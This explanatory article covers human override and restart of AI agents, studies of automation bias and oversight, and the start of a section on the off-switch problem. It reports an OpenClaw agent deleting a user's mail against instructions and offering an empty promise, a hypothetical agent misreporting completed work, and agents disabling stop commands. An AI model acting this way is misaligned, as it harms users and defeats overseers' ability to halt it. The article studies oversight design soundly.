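# Human override of autonomous AI systems and validation before restart

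## What it takes to override an AI system and to restart it

An override is a human action that blocks, reverses or takes over what an automated system is doing. Examples include a pilot disconnecting an autopilot and an office worker stopping a program that has begun to delete the wrong files. Engineers and psychologists have studied overrides for decades, mostly in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits. The subject is current again because of AI agents, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines as systems that act on their own in pursuit of complex goals, with only limited human oversight.

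After an override, someone has to decide whether the system may run again. People usually decide in a hurry, and on partial information, to stop a system. Deciding whether to restart it can take weeks, and a wrong decision can let the same fault recur.

A small case from February 2026 involved decisions about both override and restart. Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, had asked an agent called OpenClaw to sort her overfull email inbox and to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her mail. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and she had to run to the computer where the agent was working. Her screenshots show her asking it what it was doing while it issued commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes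 her as telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. The agent apologized and replied, "It won't happen again," so deciding whether to restart it meant deciding whether to believe that assurance.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Both terms are common in military policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that, in the US directive on autonomous weapons, operators on the loop can monitor a weapon and halt its attack on a target, while a weapon with the human "out of the loop" selects and engages targets with no further intervention. It notes that these categories depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on the weapon's sophistication.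 Likewise, the same AI agent can have a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on its settings.

Writers on AI often use "in the loop" more broadly. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use it for any arrangement in which people give feedback, check outputs, make decisions or label data. The narrower sense is more useful for thinking about overrides, because the two arrangements make different demands and fail in different ways.

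A person in the loop has to judge each request on its merits. The system does not act until the person answers, so the decision isn't urgent, but the work is delayed. If an agent wants to take 1,800 actions and a person spends five seconds on each, the approvals alone take two and a half hours. People under that load start to click through requests, a habit that Mitchell and colleagues discuss as "approval fatigue". A person on the loop has no requests to answer, but has to watch a stream of mostly correct work and catch a wrong step before it does damage. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output (or its silence) instead of checking for oneself, can undermine either job.

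As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, new users of Anthropic's coding agent approve individual actions before they run and interrupt in roughly 5% of turns, while experienced users approve automatically more often and interrupt in roughly 9%. Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy rather than carelessness. That may well be right, but the percentages don't show how many faults went uninterrupted or how many interruptions came too late.

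Yue seems to have made the same move without choosing it. She had come to trust the agent after it did well enough on a smaller "toy" inbox. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports her guess that the volume of mail in her real inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent's software condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep working with it. An instruction can be lost in the process. If her guess is correct, "confirm before acting" was only an instruction in the conversation, which the software did not enforce, and its loss put her on the loop.

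### The steps of an override and the time they take

An override from the edge of the loop has five steps. Someone must detect that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene, and act, for instance by pressing a stop button. Then the system needs time to halt. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) states that intervening requires both the understanding to see that action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. Yue understood within moments that she needed to act, but she lacked the control to do so from her phone.

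The response window is the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and harm that can no longer be prevented. An override succeeds only if

time to detect + understand + decide + act + halt < response window.

Nuclear engineers have worked with a condition of this kind for a long time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a guide from 2007, deals with plant workers who must open valves or throw breakers by hand during a fire. Its timeline starts when somebody or something detects the fire. Diagnosis follows, then implementation, which includes fetching tools, walking to the right room, and checking that the action had its effect. To the sum the analyst adds a margin, and the total must fit within the time available. (The response window as defined above starts earlier, at the first sign that anyone *could*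 have detected, so a slow alarm uses part of it up.)

The margin is needed because a demonstration under calm conditions makes an action look easier than it is in a real fire, where crews face locked doors, stiff handwheels, smoke, and colleagues who work less well in a breathing mask. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds within the time available once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. In one example from the Commission's guide, a crew finishes in under 15 minutes when 30 would still have avoided damage. This is a margin of 100%, but the guide warns against treating a factor of two as a general rule. It also states that its yes-or-no method of analysis may not give an answer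 when the actions are complex and the time available is "tens of minutes, at most".

Software agents can leave far less time than that to intervene. For example, a hypothetical agent that performs 20 actions a second develops a fault, and its supervisor halts it 90 seconds later. By then, it has taken 1,800 actions since the fault began. Suppose the 90 seconds were spent as follows.

| Step | Time | Actions taken meanwhile | Does a faster alarm shorten it? |
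|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 30 s | 600 | Yes |
| Understand | 25 s | 500 | Only if the alarm also identifies the fault |
| Decide | 15 s | 300 | No |
| Act | 15 s | 300 | No |
| System halts | 5 s | 100 | No |
| Total | 90 s | 1,800 | |

An alarm that sounds after two seconds instead of thirty brings the total down to 62 seconds and 1,240 actions. An alarm with no delay still leaves a minute and 1,200 actions. Shortening that minute requires other measures. A display that lists the agent's last few actions in plain words helps the supervisor understand what it is doing. A standing rule that the supervisor may stop the agent first and justify it later removes the need to call a manager first. A stop control that works from wherever the supervisor is, such as on a phone, reduces the time needed to act. The agent also halts faster if the software checks for a stop signal between single actions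 rather than only at the end of a batch.

If the unacceptable harm occurs at the hundredth action, however, the window is five seconds, and the agent needs all of it to halt. No improvement in the human response can then prevent the harm. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that failures that unfold within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, however expensive, and that if one can't be built and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. Nuclear standards apply a similar test to each safety action. The scope of one standard on operator response times, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, includes criteria for determining whether an operator can perform a given action or an automatic device must.

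### Bainbridge's ironies

The table allows the supervisor 25 seconds to understand the fault, which is generous for reasons Bainbridge's paper explains. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote about process plants and flight decks, examined what remains for people to do once designers have automated everything they can.

A designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable tries to remove the operator, but leaves behind an odd collection of rare and difficult tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Meanwhile the operator loses the routine work that kept the necessary skills alive. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use. Bainbridge argued that after months of watching, a formerly experienced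 operator may be an inexperienced one, and that the operator must take over just when something unusual is wrong and the task calls for more skill than average.

Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency also has to act on minimal information about the present situation, because they have no time to observe the process first. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand, by contrast, would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

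Bainbridge also doubted that a person could reliably watch an automatic system for failures. She cited 1950 vigilance studies by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms must therefore do the basic monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. If the computer was given the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly, a task Bainbridge called impossible. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so she advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

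Her remedies were a short period of hands-on control in each shift, practice on simulators, and responses drilled well enough to give operators time to think. The US weapons directive similarly requires regular review of operators' training, as well as an interface "readily understandable to trained operators", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

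Bainbridge's paper is an argument with few numbers, and it drew on operators who had once run their plants by hand. Mitchell and colleagues think it applies fully to AI agents. They describe experienced developers who trust an agent to follow its stated plan and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They call this "emerging evidence", which seems about right. The problem is probably worse for people who use an agent for work they have never done themselves. A new plant operator in 1983 had at least trained on the plant, but these users have no skill to fall back on when the agent fails.

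### Safe states, and harm that a halt leaves behind

For some systems, stopping is itself dangerous. Bainbridge gives the example of an aircraft in the air, which can't be shut down, so somebody or something must stabilise it. Under the nuclear guide, operators must reach and maintain "hot shutdown", because a reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction ends. In each case the operator needs a safe state, a condition in which the halted system causes no further harm. A stop button is enough if the safe state is just "off", but otherwise somebody has to work out the safe state in advance and build a way to reach it.

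Software agents fall somewhere in between. An agent that copies files to a new server and deletes the originals can be stopped safely between files, but killing it suddenly in the middle of one may leave neither a good copy nor an original. Stopping an agent halfway through paying a list of suppliers leaves some paid and some not, and whoever cleans up needs to know which.

Some actions cannot be undone after a halt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes Anthropic's data as showing that most agent actions are low-risk and reversible, and that only a tiny fraction are irreversible, such as messages to outside recipients. Still, if one in a hundred of the invented agent's 1,800 actions was an email to a customer, 18 customers have received one. The response window for those emails closed when they were sent, whereas for a file in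 a recycle bin it may stay open for weeks. This is a good reason to combine the two arrangements, with a person approving irreversible actions one by one and only watching the rest.

### Four questions before a restart

Some halts require no inquiry before the system resumes. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, imagines a driver who sees a group of preschoolers coming, pauses the car's automatic parking, and lets it continue once they have passed. The car had no fault to repair. A system that stopped because it went wrong may fail the same way if it resumes unchanged, so it needs revalidation, in which someone gathers and judges new evidence that the repaired system is safe enough to run.

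Restarting an AI system is different work from overriding it, and often falls to different people. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, somebody halts or corrects a single output. In systemic oversight, developers redesign or retrain the system, and in compliance oversight, somebody enforces legal and contractual duties. Restarting a faulty system belongs mostly to systemic and compliance oversight. It also suits people better because it allows more time. Bainbridge ended her paper by remarking that humans can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure and are less effective under it.

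Revalidation comes down to four questions.

1. What caused the fault?
2. What did someone change?
3. What evidence shows that the change works?
4. Who decides?

Yue's inbox shows how easily both questions can go unanswered. Her suspicion that compaction was the cause is plausible, but it is not a diagnosis. If the cause was something else, a repair aimed at compaction would leave the fault in place. The agent's promise does not count as a change. It came from the same system that had just deleted mail against instructions, and it includes neither a cause nor a repair. A real change might be a permission setting that stops the agent from deleting anything unless its owner clicks to approve, whatever has happened to the conversation.

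Yue had tested the agent on the toy inbox, but the test was too small to set off the process that she later blamed. Evidence for a restart has to come from conditions like those in which the fault appeared, for the same reason that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants its fire drills as realistic as safety allows. Rarer faults also require more test runs, since a few clean runs reveal little about a failure that occurs once in a thousand. Where no test can match the real conditions, a staged restart can supply some of the missing evidence. The system returns to work in steps, each with limited scope and its own conditions. For example, the agent might at first only suggest deletions, then move mail to a folder, and finally be allowed to delete it.

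The last question is who has restart authority, meaning who is entitled to decide that the system may run again. For a system that works on a private inbox, this is the inbox's owner, who also bears the loss if she is wrong. But a company that has halted a profitable system loses money every day the system is stopped, while the harm from restarting too early may fall on its customers or on strangers. Whether such a company should be its own restart authority is a separate question from whether its repair works.

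## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

To override an automated system, a person must first notice that something is wrong, and psychologists have measured how often people do. They distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the automation raises no alarm about a problem and the supervisor does nothing. In an error of commission, the automation recommends something wrong and the supervisor goes along with it, despite available information that contradicts it. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer database and then reports that its work is done. A supervisor who reads the report and moves on has made an error of omission. If the agent had first asked for permission, and the supervisor had clicked "approve" even though the same screen showed the words "live customer data", that would have been an error of commission.

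For someone on the loop, the main risk is omission errors, because most of the time the system raises no alarm and usually nothing is wrong when it doesn't. Commission errors are the main risk for someone in the loop, because each request for approval is in effect a recommendation to approve.

### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports a much-cited experiment on both errors. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail. Eighty undergraduates flew a desktop simulator for eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red, for a total of 100 events. Half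 of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. (The report's discussion gives the accuracy of students with the aid on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses in six make it 59%.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), even though the instructions conflicted with instruments they knew to be accurate. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

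Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the result as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits, but the full results are more mixed. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, students with it gave 83 correct responses on average, against 72 for students without it. Over all 100 events, the averages were 88.7 with the aid and 83.7 without. The aid therefore added about eleven correct responses on the 88 events and lost about six on the other 12. Whether the aid is worth using depends on which responses are lost, because one ignored engine fire would be worse than many unlogged map markers.

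On average, the students believed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. By that measure they trusted it too little, yet they still made errors by following it. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about what causes such errors and therefore how to prevent them. For example, telling people that the machine is fallible addresses excessive trust, but these students had already been told that.

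They were also students earning course credit, with ten minutes of practice, but professional pilots did not do much better. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, cites error rates of around 55% from flight-simulator studies of pilots, in scenarios where the information needed to catch the error was available. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that the pilots tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been present. For anyone investigating a fault before a restart, a supervisor's sincere account is therefore weak evidence of what they checked, and logs of what the screen displayed are better.

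### Steady reliability and the attention it frees

Automation complacency, the reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked, develops quickly. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people track a target and manage fuel by hand for four half-hour sessions while an automatic routine watched the engine gauges for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine had become much worse at catching its misses. They detected about a third, while people with a changeable routine detected about four fifths.

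A second experiment in the same paper removed the tracking and fuel management tasks. Participants who only had to watch the gauges detected malfunctions very efficiently, and the routine's reliability no longer made a difference. So participants could monitor the gauges, but they stopped when other work competed for their attention and the automation seemed steady.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. Earlier researchers had treated complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as a problem of decision making. People with several tasks direct their attention to where it seems to be needed, and a system that has worked for weeks seems to need little. If an agent makes one serious mistake in 2,000 steps and a proper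 check takes 30 seconds, its supervisor spends almost 17 hours on checks for every mistake found. Most people start to skip checks, and on most days nothing bad happens as a result. Attention in this sense involves more than looking, and the review also discusses people who looked at the right display but failed to take in what it showed.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect both novices and experts, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training or instructions don't prevent automation bias. In a later experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, all groups rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced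 radiologists rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also warns that knowledgeable users can make "crucial and even obvious errors".

Experience with a particular system may even make monitoring worse. In a later pair of flight-simulation experiments, participants' monitoring declined as they gained experience with the automation, and realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their ability to notice failures. A supervisor who has watched the same agent run well for six months may be less likely than a newcomer to catch its first serious fault.

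### Newer experiments with AI advice

Most of the older experiments used a few dozen participants from the United States. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be, and asked respondents about their knowledge of and experience with AI.

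People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the description of the adviser also affected the answers. The respondents were members of the public answering a survey, and their answers had no consequences for real aircraft. The researchers chose a task on which they saw no reason to expect military staff to have very different attitudes, which is plausible but still an assumption.

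If the pattern holds at work, a short introductory course may leave people at the point on the curve where they are most vulnerable. A 2025 randomised trial gives some support to that worry. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

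That gap is an average over all six cases. If the wrong advice did not affect performance on the three cases without errors, the loss on the other three was about twice as large. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped or harmed, only that wrong advice still affected physicians after 20 hours of training. The trial was also small and used written cases, whereas a physician seeing a patient can ask more questions.

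Controlled experiments on people who supervise AI agents, as opposed to people who receive a single piece of advice, remain scarce. The closest work is a set of workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), in which four groups of three oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. The participants were psychologists and computer scientists, and each had 20 minutes to check the grades on 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the grader was weak and check those areas, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops didn't measure error rates, so they don't show whether the preferred methods catch more mistakes.

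Agents may be harder to supervise than a grading system. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an agent is trying to get something done with it while also judging whether each of its steps is safe. Complacency appeared under this kind of divided attention in the 1993 experiment. The user also has much more to watch than four gauges, including the agent's written reasoning, tool choices, changes of plan and messages to other agents. Some of these details can disappear before anyone reads them.

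### Loss of skill

A complacent person fails to use a skill, and over months the skill itself may weaken, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648.

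The study was observational, so a change in the mix of patients or in the workload could account for some of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to acquire. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the tool to mark a spot, which might reverse quickly. Lost skill and a changed habit would have the same effect on a patient examined while the tool is switched off.

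The result matters for overrides because when a system is halted, people usually take over its work. If a hospital stops using a faulty detection tool and its doctors' unaided detection has dropped by a fifth, they will detect less than they did before the hospital bought the tool. Anyone who plans for a halt should therefore measure how well people do the job now without the system.

*The oversight paradox* extends the argument to office work with the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and gradually becomes less able to sense when a clause is missing. The article includes no measurements of this loss, so its claim about lawyers is a hypothesis.

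### What an approval rate can show

Figures from Anthropic seem consistent with these findings. In a March 2026 engineering post about the "auto mode" of its coding agent, the company wrote that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. In the autonomy study that also supplied the interruption rates, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Anthropic created auto mode in response to approval fatigue. It uses a classifier, a separate model that allows routine actions and blocks those that look dangerous, so that people have fewer prompts to answer.

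An approval rate of 93% does not establish automation bias, however, because it does not show how many requests should have been refused. If 70 in every 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer who refused exactly those 70 would approve 93%, but so would one who refused 70 at random and stopped only about five of the harmful ones. If only two in 1,000 were harmful, even a reviewer who approved 99% would be too strict, since they would refuse ten.

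The share of harmful requests that people approve would settle the matter, but measuring it requires knowing which requests are harmful. A company could plant some, as airport security inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. It could also have specialists review a random sample of approved requests without time pressure. Approval times are useful too, because someone who approves a forty-line command in half a second has not read it, even if the command was safe.

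Unread approvals may also cause problems in training. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible feedback loop in which poor oversight becomes training data. If a user approves a reckless command without reading it and the developer counts that approval as a good rating, training rewards the model for issuing reckless commands. Whether this happens depends on which approvals the developer uses for training.

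### When a reviewer adds errors

Reviewers let bad outputs through, but they also reject good ones. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 3% of the good ones.

| | Reviewer lets it stand | Reviewer overturns it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong outputs | 12 errors remain | 8 errors corrected |
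| 980 good outputs | 951 remain correct | about 29 new errors |

Adding the reviewer raises the number of errors from 20 to about 41. The reviewer judges good outputs correctly 97% of the time, but there are 49 times as many good outputs as wrong ones, so the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct.

The review can still be worthwhile if the errors it removes are worse than the errors it adds. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, it pays when

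*p* × *h* × (cost of a missed error) > (1 − *p*) × *f* × (cost of a wrong reversal),

where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of good outputs that the reviewer overturns. With the numbers above, the left side is 0.008 times the cost of a missed error and the right side is 0.0294 times the cost of a wrong reversal. A missed error must therefore cost more than about 3.7 times as much as a wrong reversal. For an agent that pays invoices, where a missed error sends money to a fraudster and a wrong reversal delays a payment by a day, review clears this bar easily. For an agent that tags holiday photographs it probably does not.

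The same reviewer would have been useful with a worse system. If 100 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the reviewer would correct 40 of them and spoil 27 correct outputs, reducing the errors from 100 to 87. So as a system improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same can start to add more errors than they remove. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found a similar pattern. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

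Some wrong reversals come from misjudgement, and others from algorithm aversion, which is rejecting an automated system's advice even though it is better than the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether to tie a bonus to an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. In a follow-up, the researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

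People can learn to ignore an alarm that is often false. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) uses the word "disuse" for the neglect of automation, and names false alarms as a common cause. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. For example, if an agent takes 10,000 steps and ten are faulty, an alarm that catches all ten but also sounds on 2% of the others will produce about 200 false alarms. About 19 in 20 alarms will then be false, so supervisors can end up ignoring the alarm even though it catches every fault.

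Aversion and automation bias can affect the same person at different times. A team may approve whatever its agent proposes before an incident, then refuse to use the repaired agent or overturn its good work for months afterwards. People planning a restart have to allow for both, because evidence that the repair works does not by itself lead supervisors to judge the agent sensibly again.

### Which remedies have worked

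Telling people to be careful does little. In the second experiment in the NASA report, Skitka had 144 students use the simulator, alone or in pairs, after one of three kinds of training. One group heard that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the instruments, another heard that they *must*, and a third heard about omission and commission errors, why people make them and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

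Neither the prompt nor the order to verify had any effect. Students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by the group with ordinary training. No form of training reduced omission errors. This makes sense if attention is the cause, because an event that the aid fails to announce gives people no occasion to remember what they learned, as a wrong instruction does.

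Adding a second person did not help either. Pairs missed as many unannounced events as students who worked alone, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report in their journal article on crews that pairs were just as likely to follow wrong instructions. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so nobody in the pair was free to watch. An organisation that requires two people to approve an agent's actions should not assume that it has two independent checks, especially if each person has other work and expects the other to look.

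Seeing an automated aid fail seems to make people check it more carefully than being told it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did. The experiment was small, and more thorough checking doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, though the people who made commission errors had checked least.

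Defense One (2026) reported in May on a study of West Point cadets. Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, told the outlet that the study suggests training against automation bias "could be effective", but that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the US military at present. This seems to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias, but both can be true if training reduces the errors without eliminating them, as Skitka's figures also show.

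Experiments on whether accountability reduces errors have had mixed results. When Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But they may already have been more careful, so feeling accountable may be a sign of diligence rather than its cause. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later found, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), that students made fewer errors when they had to account for their accuracy or their overall performance. Professional pilots presumably feel accountable for their flights already, so telling them that they are has less effect. Office workers who approve an agent's requests may respond more like the students.

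Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether the recommendations are right or wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, with an AI system about as accurate as the people it advised. An explanation can help if it makes checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI system's help, and found that explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made a mistake easy to see. For example, if an agent reports that it deleted files because they were duplicates, displaying each pair side by side would let its supervisor check the claim, instead of only giving the supervisor a reason to agree.

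The evidence for forced delays and similar measures is somewhat better. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people. One group had to wait before the AI system's suggestion appeared, another had to commit to their own answer first, and another saw the suggestion only if they asked for it. Taken together, these measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, which makes it hard to get these designs adopted. Mitchell and colleagues recommend "strategic points of friction" of this kind for agents, along with rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue.

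Friction, or forced reflection before a decision, suits a person in the loop because the system waits for an answer. It does not suit a person on the loop who has to stop a running system, because reflecting uses up the time available to respond. Drivers who must take over from an automated car are an extreme case.

For people on the loop, the most promising remedy is to give them back some of the work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) repeated the engine-monitoring task from 1993, but returned the task to some participants for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. After the automation resumed, these participants caught more of its failures than those who had never had the task back. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (Farrell and Lewandowsky, 2000), which reproduces complacency in a computer simulation of human learning, also lists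 intermittent control among the known ways to prevent it. This approach resembles Bainbridge's advice about hands-on control in each shift, and would also help preserve skill. However, it gives up some of the labour saving from automation, and some agents work too fast, or at too high a volume, for a person to sensibly take over any part of the job for ten minutes.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

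*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use, for instance to assess defendants or benefit claims. Green's first objection, based on this research, is that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they fail to notice the algorithm's errors and often make its results worse when they intervene.

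Green also argues that policies requiring human oversight do harm. A government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. The official's presence gives the public a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the official is blamed instead of the people who bought or built the system. Green wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it must justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public and its representatives should then be able to review that justification and reject it.

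Gaube and colleagues accept much of this. They cite Green's point that oversight is sometimes not humanly possible, and warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. But they think oversight can work if it is designed deliberately. They consider oversight effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so an official's presence alone doesn't count. They also distinguish three things a policy might expect of an overseer. The least demanding is to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Detecting errors is harder. The most demanding is for the person and system together to do better than either alone, which requires the person to intervene when outputs are wrong and leave the right ones in place.

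The experiments support Green most strongly on the last two. Students, pilots, radiologists and physicians all missed errors or accepted wrong advice at high rates, and Vaccaro and colleagues' review suggests that a person and a system together usually perform worse than the better of the two alone. His argument is weaker where the failure is obvious and the person only has to stop the system. Yue could see that her agent was deleting her inbox without being better than it at sorting email. A ban on relying on human review could also remove a check that does more good than harm. In the invented example, the reviewer doubles the number of errors but is still worth having if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong reversal.

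According to a summary by Faas and colleagues, Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has four things: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (which someone exhausted or drunk lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. The claim that all four are necessary is convincing, but Skitka's experiment makes it doubtful that they are sufficient. Its participants had working buttons and instruments that they knew to be accurate, and they reported investing as much effort as the students without an aid, yet they missed 41% of the unannounced events. Checking these conditions therefore can't replace measuring how many faults the overseer catches.

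Green and several of his critics agree on this more than they seem to. *The oversight paradox* defends human oversight, but argues that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer. Overseers would have to demonstrate this under working conditions, with planted faults as rare as real ones and their other tasks still to do, since people in the 1993 experiment monitored almost perfectly when they had nothing else to do. The two sides still disagree about timing. Green would keep a system out of use until the agency has shown that its overseers can do the job, whereas Gaube and colleagues' definition is based on the harm that oversight prevents, much of which can only be measured once the system is running.

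## The off-switch game and safely interruptible agents

Someone who notices a fault in time and decides to intervene can still fail if the system can get around the override. Unlike a conveyor belt, a software agent that plans several steps ahead might do this. If it ranks plans by how likely they are to complete the task, a plan that disables the stop command can rank above one that leaves it working. This can happen without any survival instinct, because switching the agent off would leave the task unfinished.

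Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop* that engineers have made real progress on the problem of systems that resist interruption, but have no robust solution. Much of the theory starts from a model of a single decision.

### A machine that can act, switch off or ask

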